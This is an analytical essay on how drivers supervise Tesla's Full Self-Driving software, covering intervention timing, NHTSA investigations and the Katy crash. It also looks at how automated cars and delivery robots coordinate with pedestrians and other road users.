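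The same movement of the car can fall under several of these headings. When the car creeps forward at an intersection, one driver brakes for fear of a collision and another takes over because the people behind are waiting. Rolling through a stop sign is illegal, though Nordhoff and De Winter note that people generally accept it. Some of their interviewees switched the software off to prevent it, while one of Perry and Ammari's drivers thought the car would flow better if it rolled through whenever no other cars were around. The car can record which pedal each driver pressed but not why, so we can't tell how many errors the software made by counting interventions.

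Some drivers switched the software off for reasons that had little to do with how well it drove. They liked driving, the trip was too short to bother, or the system could not pull out of the driveway or park. Fatigue was also a reason for switching off the FSD beta, which fits the drivers who found supervising it harder work than driving.

Nordhoff and De Winter model the driver and the software as equivalent agents, since each assesses the other and either can switch the software off. The software does so when it detects too little attention from the driver or when conditions exceed what it can handle. The two are not equivalent in what follows, because the driver then has to take over, ready or not, while a driver who cannot cope has no one to hand the car to. One of Perry and Ammari's interviewees described a right-angle bend on a back road where the software would sometimes disengage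 because it could not see around the corner. A driver who had not been following the road could, he said, "theoretically drive off a cliff".

Drivers disagreed about how predictable such handovers are. One woman said the software had never switched off on her without an understandable reason. For another driver, it switched off without warning in heavy traffic on a six-lane highway.

### How long the driver has

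Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, and a van has stopped across its lane 25 metres ahead. Braking firmly at 7 m/s², the car needs about 12.8 metres to stop (its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration). That leaves 12.2 metres, which the car covers in about 0.9 seconds. In that time the driver has to notice that the software is not braking, decide to act and get a foot on the brake pedal.

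The time a driver has to intervene shrinks quickly as speed rises, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed and the car covers the remaining distance faster.

| Speed | Distance needed to brake | Distance left before braking must start | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 5.7 m | 19.3 m | 2.2 s |
| 30 mph | 12.8 m | 12.2 m | 0.9 s |
| 40 mph | 22.9 m | 2.1 m | 0.1 s |

On a wet road that limits deceleration to 4 m/s², the driver at 30 mph has 0.2 seconds to start braking. Even a slight delay beyond the deadline greatly increases the impact speed. On the dry road, a driver who starts braking after 1.5 seconds slows only from 30 mph to about 24 mph before reaching the van.

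Someone driving by hand faces the same physics but starts braking earlier. A supervisor may have seen the van just as early, but the software usually brakes for vans, and the supervisor can't tell that it has failed to until about when it should have started. If the supervisor waits half a second to see whether it will brake, the car travels 6.7 metres and 0.4 seconds remain.

A driver who brakes early leaves enough time to correct an error, but never finds out whether the software would have coped. Waiting reveals whether it copes, but can leave too little time to correct a failure. If a driver would put up with 10,000 needless brake presses to avoid one crash, then in any single encounter it makes sense to brake whenever the chance that the software will fail exceeds one in 10,000. These interventions are the right decisions even though almost all of them will be unnecessary. Over months,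 though, the driver learns very little about what the software can do in the situations that look most dangerous.

Braking needlessly is also risky, because a car that slows sharply for no visible reason may be hit from behind. Drivers can partly avoid this problem by slowing down before they reach a doubtful spot. At 20 mph they have more than twice as long as at 30, enough to watch the software for a moment and still stop. They can also keep a foot over the brake, which saves the time needed to move it there. One of Perry and Ammari's interviewees drove like this, always a hundredth of a second from grabbing the wheel by his own estimate, and called it exhausting.

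### How drivers predict errors

A driver who knows where an error is likely can be ready before the 0.9 seconds begin. Tesla does not publish a list of such places and drivers cannot inspect the software, so they draw on experience to form their own informal explanations of how it works and use them to predict what it will do. Researchers call these explanations *folk theories*.

Most of the drivers' explanations for errors that Perry and Ammari collected are about what the car can detect. One man's car tried to stop in the middle of the road at the crest of a hill, and he concluded that it could not detect the road on the other side. Another had watched his car swerve around a deer but drive straight over large boxes and potholes. A third thought that the car would avoid only things that looked like cones. A driver whose car stopped dead in busy streets believed it sensed too many moving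 things at once. The owner of a Polestar, which runs a different and simpler system, thought the reverse after crossing Montana and North Dakota, that his car needed steady traffic around it to keep going.

A theory can be wrong about the cause and still be useful. The man with the hill doesn't need to know what the cameras registered, as long as he expects trouble at the next crest. The belief about cones is too simple, as the deer example shows, but anyone who holds it will steer around debris without waiting for the car to do so. Theories do harm when drivers use them to decide when it is safe to relax. Drivers call sudden deceleration for no visible reason *phantom braking*. One woman attributed it on the freeway to the shadows of overpasses, so she can expect it at overpasses on sunny days, but if she is wrong, she will be least prepared for it everywhere else. Another interviewee had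 given up explaining it. Nordhoff and De Winter's drivers sometimes stopped using the system for a while because of it.

Perry and Ammari argue that carmakers should explain the software's decisions to drivers and give them a proper channel for reporting faults. The case for the channel is strong, since only one of the 16 described using the button that sends Tesla a recording, and he never learned what happened to his recording. The case for explanations is weaker, at least for software that consists of one large neural network, because Tesla may not have an explanation short and reliable enough to help someone at a junction. A map of the places where other drivers often take over would probably help drivers more than a theory of why they do.

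Drivers already keep a mental map of where the software is likely to fail. One took over at junctions where more than two roads met, because the car seemed to commit to the wrong one. Another knew that his car would not slow down soon enough when it left the highway for a road with a 35 mph limit. A third had learned to take the wheel at roadworks wherever the painted line disappeared under the concrete barrier, because the car followed the line. Drivers also expected problems at roundabouts, on left turns across oncoming traffic and on stretches of road that snowploughs had torn up. These drivers intervene before anything has gone wrong, often before the software has done anything at all. Nordhoff and De Winter likewise found that frequent disengagements occurred partly because drivers switched the software off in advance when they trusted their own skill more than the car's in the situation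 ahead.

Drivers learn where to expect errors on the routes they drive often, such as the commute and the school run. This knowledge doesn't help them in a strange city, which may be why some drivers in Nordhoff and De Winter's study did not use the software on unfamiliar roads. New subscribers have not yet learned where to expect errors, even on their regular routes.

As a last resort, drivers leave the software off. One man avoided it near a crowded boardwalk, where people cross everywhere. Another did not trust it in snow, because it could brake harder than a human would and make the car slide. Others mentioned fog and heavy rain. By contrast, one driver said that on a familiar highway commute he could "sing and dance and eat dinner", provided he held the wheel and looked ahead. These choices are reasonable, and they mean that the miles driven with the software on come disproportionately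 from places where drivers expect it to do well.

Ten of the twelve Tesla drivers in Perry and Ammari's study had the version called FSD Beta, so some of these weaknesses may be gone. People probably still learn the software's weaknesses in the same way.

### What an update does to this knowledge

Suppose a driver has let the software take the same left turn 50 times over ten weeks of commuting without a problem. With 95% confidence, those turns rule out only a failure rate worse than about one in 17, and only for the version of the software that made them. When Tesla releases a new version, the driver cannot know whether that record still applies. Retraining a single network to fix one behaviour may alter others, and nobody at Tesla can tell each owner which of their own junctions the new version handles differently.

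An unexpected new fault is more serious for the driver than an unexpected fix. After a fix, the driver keeps taking over where the fault used to occur, out of habit, and loses only a little convenience. But when an update introduces a fault where the old version was reliable, the driver has had months of good experience there and isn't ready to brake.

After a new release, some of Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees sensibly used the software briefly to find its limits, or left it off until Tesla had fixed the bugs. Testing it in traffic takes time and some nerve, and an owner who doesn't follow software news may not realise there is anything to test.

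There is little direct evidence on the effects of updates. One of Perry and Ammari's drivers had a gravel road near his home where the car always jerked. He reported the problem repeatedly and it improved after an update, but he could not tell whether his reports had helped. Perry and Ammari also suggest that phantom braking may come and go with software versions, but they base this on one driver's mention of "the latest bout", which could mean many things. No one seems to have measured whether drivers intervene later or less well in the weeks after an update, although Tesla has the records to do it.

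### Warnings in poor visibility

Low sun can wash out a camera's image while the driver, with the visor down, still sees the road well enough. Drivers cannot directly tell when the image is poor, so they depend on the car's warnings to know when to expect an error. Tesla introduced software to provide these warnings in 2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. The software, which NHTSA calls the *degradation detection system*, is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and alert the driver.

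NHTSA began investigating FSD collisions in reduced visibility in October 2024, after four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, with six more recent incidents under review. In the crashes NHTSA had examined, the system did not detect ordinary conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or it alerted the driver only immediately before the impact. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's answers, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

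An alert immediately before impact comes too late to help. At 30 mph, even one second's warning is too short for the car to brake to a stop, not counting the driver's reaction time. The driver might have seen the vehicle ahead without an alert, and Tesla can fairly point out that watching for it is the driver's job. But supervision offers the least protection when conditions such as fog and dust obscure the view of both the driver and the software.

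Tesla has tried to fix the system. It reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 Tesla also said publicly that a new way of processing camera data had eliminated the problem with glare. But when NHTSA closed the first stage of the case in March 2026, it still did not know when Tesla had sent out the update or which cars had it, and owners would have had even less chance of knowing.

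The count of nine crashes is not enough to calculate a crash rate, and the true number may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD on, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. The investigation was still open in October 2026, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described it alongside a new crash in California. A Tesla had driven through the cones and flares of a freeway closure and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that the software was active.

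### Red lights and wrong-way turns

In a second investigation, opened on 7 October 2025 and covering about 2.9 million cars, NHTSA is examining whether some errors happen too suddenly for anyone to correct. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and nobody killed. Most involve a car entering an intersection against a red light or moving into a lane of oncoming traffic. NHTSA does not dispute that the driver is responsible, but it wants to establish whether an unexpected manoeuvre can "forestall the driver's supervision".

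In six of the crashes, the car had run a red light, and four of those crashes injured someone. In at least some of the six, the car had first stopped completely. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) identifies 44 complaints as the basis for the investigation. In one, a Florida driver said the software had driven well for almost all of a two-hour trip. The car then waited first in line at a red light for about 45 seconds before accelerating through it without warning. He said no one was crossing. NHTSA has not verified his account.

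In theory, this driver had more time than the one approaching the van. If a stationary car sets off at 2 m/s² and crossing traffic begins six metres beyond the line, the driver has about 2.2 seconds to start braking. But the car has already managed the difficult part, which was stopping, and the driver has had no decision to make for 45 seconds. A driver might also assume the car is moving because the light has turned green. Most people at a red light are waiting for the car to move, and here they would have to recognise that movement as an error.

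Wrong-way incidents leave drivers less time to intervene. Two cars approaching each other, each travelling at 30 mph, close an 80-metre gap in three seconds, and braking alone does not get the driver out of the other car's lane. Some complainants said that the software changed into an opposing lane with little notice, or gave no sign of what it was about to do. This failure differs from the missing alerts in fog, where the system did not report its own poor vision. If the complaints are right, these drivers had no indication of the car's next move and could only try to predict it.

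Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA thought the fault might be repeatable. According to NHTSA, Tesla has since acted to address it there. Local drivers, unlike people passing through, could have learned to take over at that intersection, as Perry and Ammari's interviewees did at theirs.

The complaints come from people who chose to write in, and 58 incidents among millions of cars can't show how often the software errs. But one well-documented case would be enough to answer NHTSA's question by showing that an attentive driver had no time to intervene. By December 2025 the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from manufacturers and four media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) required Tesla to state, for every incident, the time between the first alert and the violation, and the car's speed at that alert.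 For each crash, Tesla must also supply a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation and say whether an attentive driver could have intervened. With those figures, anyone could replace the invented van example with real cases.

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. A week earlier, the company told NHTSA (2026) that 8,313 records still needed manual review and that it could process about 300 a day. It received an extension to 23 February for part of the request. In March, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April to describe the changes it had made to the software. That extension appears to be the latest official step in the case.

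### A crash after the driver overrode the software

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, reached a junction at the end of a residential street, where all traffic must turn right. The car went straight on, crossed a driveway and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. FSD was on, as the driver told police, and early reports treated the crash as a possible failure of the software.

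The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, recovered the car's data. According to its report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and the car was going more than 70 mph when it crashed. The speed limit was 30 mph, and the crash happened in daylight on a dry road. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 70 metres to stop from 70 mph, more than five times as far as from 30 mph.

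Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* reported that the acceleration had disabled FSD. The NTSB wrote only that the driver overrode it, which is different because pressing the accelerator normally changes the speed without ending the software's control. The NTSB has not yet explained which functions were still running in the last seconds before the crash or what they did.

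It is also unclear why the driver pressed the pedal. He told police that he had passed out, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, which also reported that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The searches suggest that he found the software too timid, and impatience is a common reason for using the accelerator, but they are poor evidence of what he meant to do that evening. He may have fainted with his foot on the pedal, or pressed the wrong one. The Next Web overstated the evidence when it reported that the NTSB had found the driver at fault, since the findings are preliminary and the agency has not determined a probable cause. AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026) was more careful, though its headline also goes beyond what the NTSB has concluded. NHTSA is conducting its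 own investigation.

If the pedal data are right, the software did not choose the speed, but it is harder to say whether it should have allowed it. A car with cameras and a map could block full acceleration towards the end of a 30 mph street, and in Katy that might have saved a life. But the same software misreads red lights and fails to detect cars in fog, and if it wrongly stops on a railway crossing, the driver needs the accelerator to work. A limit that applied only to extreme inputs, such as a fully pressed pedal at more than twice the speed limit, would still allow nearly every legitimate use of the accelerator.

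## How road users settle who goes first, and where the software falters

When two cars meet on a street that parked vans have narrowed to one lane, often no written rule determines which driver should wait. One driver might slow and pull in behind a van, and the other might take this as an offer and come through, all within a few seconds. This is *informal coordination*, in which road users settle who goes first through movement, timing, gestures and glances where the written rules don't.

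Traffic law sets priority in advance, for instance by giving it to cars on the main road or pedestrians on a crossing. Two road users can also settle who goes first between themselves on the spot, sometimes in ways that break the law. *Autonomous Individuals in Autonomous Vehicles* (Stayton, Cefkin and Zhang, 2017), a study from a Nissan research centre, gives the example of a driver who may have to cross a double yellow line to get past roadworks or a crash. This can be illegal in the United States, but everyone else at the scene expects it.

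Road users coordinate informally through deliberate signals, such as an indicator, a horn or a wave. They also infer a driver's intentions from the car's speed and position, even when the driver chooses not to signal. FSD controls speed and position, so it takes part in this coordination at every junction, whether or not Tesla designed it to.

### How movement carries meaning

Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction at Stockholm University, has studied these exchanges for about a decade, mostly on video. In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024), Brown lists five elements that drivers combine to make or accept an offer, ask for something, or show urgency: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping.

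Drivers slow down to open a space for someone waiting to merge, and creep over the line at a junction to claim the next turn. Brown (2017), in *The Social Life of Autonomous Cars*, calls such moves *pre-actions* because they prepare other people for what is about to happen, as a speaker does by putting a hand on the microphone before an announcement. Creeping is a low-risk way to make a claim, since a car that has moved half a metre can still stop at once if someone else goes.

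The same movements can also mean nothing. A gap may only be a safe following distance. Pauses are especially hard to read, because a driver stopped with a clear road ahead may be giving way, looking at a phone or trying to restart a stalled engine. People judge partly by how long the pause lasts. A one-second pause at a junction looks like courtesy, but after five seconds most people would suspect a problem.

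Eye contact helps road users settle who goes first, but its meaning varies from place to place. Around Boston, pedestrians step out tentatively and check whether the approaching driver is slowing down or has seen them, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People*. In parts of New York, pedestrians and drivers purposely avoid eye contact to force the other to yield. A pedestrian who looks away there may therefore be trying to make the car yield, while one in Boston may not have seen it.

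### A four-way stop, second by second

At an American four-way stop, every driver has to stop, so drivers on the main road have no priority. Under the usual rule, the first car to stop goes first, and if two cars stop together, the one on the right goes first. Drivers who stop half a second apart can easily disagree about whether they stopped together.

Suppose Ana is heading north and stops half a second before Ben, who is coming from her right. Ana should go first, but if they both think they tied, it is Ben's turn. The table compares what happens when Ana drives with what might happen if software drove her car and nobody corrected it. The times are invented.

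| Time | Ana drives | Software drives Ana's car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Ana stops at the line | The car stops at the line |
| 0.5 s | Ben stops | Ben stops |
| 1 s | Ana creeps forward half a metre | The car stands still |
| 1.5 s | Ben sees her move and stays put | Ben waits for the car to go |
| 2 s | Ana sees him waiting and accelerates | The car stands still |
| 3 s | Ana is crossing | Ben takes the pause as an offer and starts |
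| 3.2 s | Ana is crossing | The car starts too |
| 4 s | Ana is crossing | Both have braked |
| 6 s | Ana is out of Ben's way and he sets off | Both are standing beyond their lines |

When Ana drives, her creep forward at one second mostly settles who goes first, because it shows Ben that she means to go while both can still change their minds. The software gives him no such sign, so he has to interpret the pause, and his interpretation is reasonable. After the false start, the problem is harder than before, because each car has now moved to go first and then yielded.

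False starts are likely when drivers can judge each other's intentions only from pauses. In a simple model, two drivers each wait a random time between one and four seconds, then go unless the other has visibly started. If waiting times are spread evenly over *T* seconds and drivers take *r* seconds to notice that the other car is moving, the chance that both start is 1 − (1 − *r*/*T*)². With *T* at three seconds, that chance is 31% if *r* is half a second and 56% if *r* is a full second. Creeping forward early avoids most of this risk because it shows one driver's intention before the other has to guess.

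Brown describes much the same sequence in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), after filming self-driving cars in the United States. The cars drive up to a four-way stop, wait, and take a very long time to decide whether to go. Sometimes they then set off at the same moment as another car and stop again. Brown considers timing one of the main challenges. Human drivers notice when a car moves a little or slows slightly, predict what it will do next and act on the prediction. A car that sends the right signal a second late may therefore be responding to a situation that no longer exists. Brown does not name the makers or give any durations, so the account supports the order of events in the table but not the times in seconds.

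The problem dates back to at least 2009, when a Google test car could not get through a four-way stop because it kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, while they kept inching forward, according to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *How Autonomous Cars' Safety Features Clash With Normal Driving*. The other drivers were inching forward to claim their turns.

### The video studies of 2017 and 2023

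Because carmakers keep most of their test data private, Brown and Laurier (2017), in *The Trouble with Autopilots*, used public YouTube videos to study how people in assisted and automated cars, and the drivers around them, make sense of what those cars do. In his 2017 article, Brown describes a collection of 93 clips lasting 10.5 hours in all. Most showed Tesla's Autopilot, three showed similar systems from Volvo and Honda, and nine, totalling only 11 minutes, showed Google's self-driving cars. Several more incidents came from a talk by a Google engineer. The researchers mostly left out promotional videos and chose reviews and travelogues, many of which included long stretches of silent driving.

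In one Autopilot clip, a Tesla is in the right lane of a busy highway and a pickup truck is about to merge ahead of it. The Tesla's driver signals left to make room. A silver car approaching in the left lane stops accelerating, which opens a space, but Autopilot stays in the right lane. After the silver car speeds up again, Autopilot changes lanes directly in front of it. Brown considers this doubly rude because the Tesla appeared to turn down an offer and then cut in on the person who had made it.

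Autopilot had correctly checked that there was enough room, but it could not recognise that the room was an offer, or that the offer had lapsed. The Tesla driver was supervising and could have steered into the space himself or cancelled the manoeuvre when the silver car sped up, but he did neither. He said afterwards of the other driver that moving over "wasn't something he was exactly encouraging". Nobody asked the silver car's driver what he had thought, so Brown infers it from how the car moved, as other drivers would have. The Tesla driver's remark makes the inference more convincing.

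The Google clips show prototypes of cars intended to drive themselves, so they are evidence of how automation behaves rather than how people supervise it. In one, two Google cars are approaching a junction, and the second leaves a gap behind the first. A man in a red car crosses the highway and squeezes in between them. Chris Urmson, the engineer giving the talk, got a laugh by asking what the man was thinking. Brown suggests that he took the gap for an invitation, but concedes that he may have forced his way in. The second Google car slowed and made room, so it responded safely even if its gap had misled him.

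Another Google car reached a four-way stop just before a white car on the cross street. It edged forward, but too little to show that it was about to go. The white car's driver took this for hesitation and went first. The Google car braked abruptly, and the driver behind had to stop quickly to avoid hitting it.

For a larger study, *The Halting Problem*, Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen examined 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos. They found that self-driving cars had particular trouble with yielding, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023). In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car slows as it approaches, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When they start to cross, the car moves off and they jump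 back onto the pavement. Someone in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

Stopping for the family was at most a minor mistake, even though they had waved the car on, since plenty of human drivers also insist on giving way. The danger came when the car moved off after they had accepted, because it had stood still for 11 seconds, a signal that it was safe to cross. Brown's comment that such a car "ends up driving into them anyway" describes a worse outcome than this example, in which the family got out of the way.

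The family met a car with nobody in the driver's seat. The university's account mentions FSD as one of the systems then on the road, but not how many of the 70 videos show it. The study is therefore more informative about automated driving's mistakes than about how often a supervising driver corrects them.

In the videos Brown has studied, the software most often responds to an unusual situation by stopping the car. He has seen cars stop because a traffic cone was slightly out of place, or because another driver was slow to enter a four-way stop. Hannah Pelikan, a researcher at Linköping University who films self-driving shuttle buses, points out that human interaction has no "time-out mode". People keep interpreting a stopped vehicle, and may be making room for it to go. Stopping can also block the road, as when Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in intersections and traffic lanes during a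 power outage in San Francisco, which Smith discusses in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. A supervised car that stops without reason has someone on board who can get it moving again.

YouTube clips are good evidence that a misunderstanding can happen, and researchers can replay them to see which movement caused it, but they don't reliably show how often it happens. People upload drives that are impressive, funny or alarming, and enthusiasts may choose different drives from critics. Brown reports that Autopilot drove without incident most of the time. Even randomly chosen footage would have to run far longer than 18 hours to catch rare errors reliably.

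### The driver as go-between

In a supervised car, the software controls the movement, but other road users see a person at the wheel and assume that person is driving. The supervising driver has to read other people's signals that the software misses and compensate for any movements of the car that would mislead people outside.

In the online forum thread *Self driving cars are still decades away*, an FSD user describes the software stopping for a cyclist who starts to move while facing across the car's path. The driver can tell from the cyclist's gaze and the start of a turn that the bicycle will not cross in front of him. If he presses the accelerator, the interruption lasts about a second. This is one person's account, with no date or software version, but it shows a kind of cue that a driver can use and the software may not.

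The accelerator is the driver's most useful tool. If Ana were supervising at the four-way stop, she could press it lightly at one second to add the half-metre creep that the software left out. Ben would see an ordinary, confident driver, and the software would stay engaged. As with braking, a driver who waits to see what the software does may be too late, since an offer like the silver car's on the highway lasts only a moment.

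Waving a pedestrian across is riskier because the supervisor is signaling that the car will wait, but the software is driving and has no record of the signal. When someone drives by hand, the person who waves also controls the brake. With the software driving, the car might move off as the pedestrian steps out, as the driverless car did with the family. The safe way is to brake first, which switches FSD off, and then wave. Eye contact has a similar weakness, since it shows a pedestrian that the driver has seen them, but the software may still not have detected them.

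Some drivers prefer to take over before the software does anything they would have to explain, including those of Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees who feared embarrassment or angry people behind them. They were right to expect blame, since people in other cars can't tell whether the driver or the software chose to hesitate. Passengers have a similar effect. Stayton and her colleagues put 14 people in a simulated automated car that met roadworks and an accident, then interviewed them. Several said they would trust such a car with their own safety more readily than with that of friends or family, and one said he would turn the automation off if his partner were on board. The study concludes that people show responsibility by taking control, regardless of the crash statistics. The simulated car was more automated than any Tesla, but the motive would apply at least as much to drivers who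 really are responsible.

In a 2024 video, a driver is late to intervene between his car's software and a road worker. Futurism's *Watch a Self-Driving Tesla Get Completely Baffled by a Road Worker* reported that Scott Woods, a Tesla enthusiast, was supervising FSD 12.4.1 on a 20-minute drive from Sausalito to San Francisco. When the car met a road worker in bright orange holding a stop sign, it began to steer left, as if to go around him, and stopped on the yellow line in the middle of the road. For several seconds the worker repeatedly gestured for it to get out of the way. Woods took the wheel when a vehicle came around the bend from the other direction, and steered right to let it pass.

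The worker's signals were deliberate and emphatic, and far easier to read than a car creeping forward at a junction. Woods presumably understood them before he acted. He was filming a demonstration, and his video's title gives the number of interventions, so he had a reason to wait and see whether the software would respond correctly without him. The worker could see a man behind the wheel and must have thought the man was ignoring him.

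### Whether training on human driving has helped

Most of these examples come from older systems, or from cars whose software nobody outside the company can inspect. Since 2024, FSD has used a single network trained on video of human driving, and there is a good argument that such a network should be better at informal coordination. The training videos show many drivers creeping, pausing and accepting gaps, and a network that copies them closely enough will do the same at the same moments, without anyone having to define a pre-action or write a rule for when to creep. Deep learning is one of several ways to model how drivers negotiate, and *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviews attempts that range from optimisation theory to cognitive science.

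A network trained to copy human drivers can blend their different choices into one that none of them made. Suppose that in nearly identical recordings of a four-way stop, half the drivers accelerate at 2 m/s² and half stay still. A network trained to minimise the average squared error of its predictions will predict 1 m/s², a slow start that Ben would find hard to interpret. Developers can avoid this by making the network choose between complete manoeuvres instead of averaging them. Tesla has published too little about its training to show how well it avoids this problem.

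The recordings also leave out part of what the human drivers did, such as any nod or wave before pulling out. The network controls only steering and speed, so at best it reproduces the pulling out without the gesture. The other people in the recordings were also responding to a human driver. If the software starts even half a second later than that driver did, other road users may respond differently, which puts the network in a situation that its training videos cover less well.

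The road-worker video counts against the strongest version of the argument, because FSD 12 was already the new kind of software. But it was an early version, and it handled long stretches of complex road on the same drive without help. For later versions, there is little evidence beyond owners' impressions. One owner, commenting on the newsletter of the technology writer Zvi Mowshowitz, said that sceptics on Tesla forums "did a complete 180" after FSD 13 came out. Those owners may well have noticed a real improvement, but their change of opinion doesn't show whether the car became better at negotiating with other road users, or only smoother and less prone to other errors.

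*Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (2025) used precise vehicle tracking and video from the driver's position to record how Teslas stopped, moved off and followed other vehicles at junctions in field tests. The cars braked responsively but accelerated more conservatively, and a gentle start can look like hesitation to someone waiting on the cross street. However, the study tested an older feature, not FSD, and examined how the cars responded to signs and signals rather than to other drivers.

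There is better evidence that Waymo's driverless cars have changed. They were known for extreme politeness, but some San Franciscans have begun to notice more assertive driving. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) quotes a driver who watched two of them change lanes at the same time in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone do so, and who compared them to aggressive taxi drivers. Her account shows that a company can make its cars more assertive, but not that they coordinate better, because coordination depends on other people being able to predict what the cars will do. It also doesn't show whether imitating human drivers caused the change.

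Pixel Envy's *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers*, a blog post responding to the Journal, argues that the change is a mistake because caution and deference are probably what made Waymo's cars safe. It says the cars should follow the law, including the order of an all-way stop. That is a good reason not to copy people who roll through stop signs, but it does not help when two drivers disagree about who arrived first. A car that stops fully and then promptly creeps forward still follows the rule, and the creeping shows other drivers how the car has applied it.

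Waymo's crash record suggests that a car can be awkward to share a junction with and still crash less than human drivers do. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. In six of them, another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to someone. The drivers behind may not have expected it to yield, but they may equally have been following too closely, and human drivers also get hit from behind while yielding. Overall, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the cities covered by IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A good crash record for FSD would therefore not show that it has learned to coordinate with other road users.

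A more direct test would be to count how often FSD drivers press the accelerator within a few seconds of stopping at an all-way stop, and compare software versions at the same junctions. If training on human driving has taught the software when to go, drivers should need to prompt it less often. The count would miss delays that drivers no longer mind, so researchers would also need to measure how long the car waits and how often it starts and stops again.

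## What pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers do to make room

Other road users also make up for the software's errors. If a car on FSD stops halfway out of a side street, drivers on the main road slow down or steer around it, and a cyclist may have to wait until it clears the bicycle lane. This is *accommodation work*, meaning whatever people around a machine do to fit it into their own activity. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, describe how people do this around the knee-high, six-wheeled robots that deliver shopping and coffee in Milton Keynes and Northampton. They followed the robots on their rounds over three days and filmed about 12 hours of video.

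People rarely paid the robots much attention but kept making way for them. Two pedestrians walking side by side went into single file. Another turned sideways and lifted a bag to fit between a robot and a lamp post. A man delivering food to a restaurant moved his trolley three times in about ten seconds and held back a traffic cone until the robot had gone by. Sometimes people could not adapt in time. One pedestrian nearly tripped over a robot that braked abruptly at markings on the ground, though nothing was in its way.

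Studies of delivery robots have repeatedly found people helping the machines, according to *Walking with Robots* (2026), which cites passers-by in Tallinn who helped robots stuck in the snow. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) draws on more than 120 hours of fieldwork with delivery robots in Seoul and on interviews with couriers, sanitation workers, building managers and others who regularly shared space with them. It calls these people "involuntary contributors". People who work on the street meet the robots more often than those who only pass through. For cars running driver-assistance software, the equivalent group would include bus drivers, couriers and road crews.

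Making room for a machine resembles ordinary courtesy between drivers, but it may go unacknowledged. When a driver lets someone out of a side street, the other driver usually raises a hand or at least hurries through. In Northampton, a window cleaner stopped work and stepped aside for a robot, which then slowed down. The cleaner told it to hurry up and gave it a little kick. Pelikan and her colleagues note that accommodating someone implies some give and take, which is difficult to build into a robot. This is easier with a supervised car, because its driver can wave thanks and press the accelerator to use the space.

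Defensive driving means protecting yourself against other people's mistakes, for instance by keeping a long gap to whatever is in front. Pressing the brake once can be both defensive driving and accommodation. People routinely make room for human drivers too, so only the effort beyond what a competent human driver in the same car would have required counts against the software.

### Shuttle buses, horns and a delivery trial

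People may take chances with a 35 kg robot that they would not take with a Tesla, because the robot can't hurt them the way a car can. Shuttle buses are a closer comparison. Over two and a half years, Pelikan collected 18 hours of video of automated buses in Linköping, Sweden, for *Designing Robot Sound-In-Interaction* (Pelikan and Jung, 2023). The buses follow a programmed route and cannot steer around anything. A professional driver on board takes over when a bus gets stuck.

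When cyclists came close, the buses kept braking, sometimes hard, where a human driver would have braked less or not at all. The safety drivers learned to expect it. In one recording, a driver sees a group of cyclists approaching, braces his leg and announces "here comes the brake" just before the bus slows, a warning the cyclists did not have.

Pelikan and Jung then tried out sounds that might keep people clear of the bus. When it played "The Wheels on the Bus", cyclists moved over early, and some waved. A handbell worked more like an order. Three pedestrians standing in the way looked up at the first ring, shuffled aside at the next few and moved further each time the ringing grew more urgent, until the bus could get through. The sounds gave people better notice, but they smoothed the bus's journey by getting other people to move out of its way more.

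FSD can steer around people, so the rate of needless braking in Linköping can't be used to estimate the rate for Teslas. But people probably respond to a Tesla that slows without an obvious reason much as they did to the vehicles there. A supervising driver who anticipates needless braking can also override it with the accelerator, so how much people outside the car have to adapt depends partly on how quickly the driver acts.

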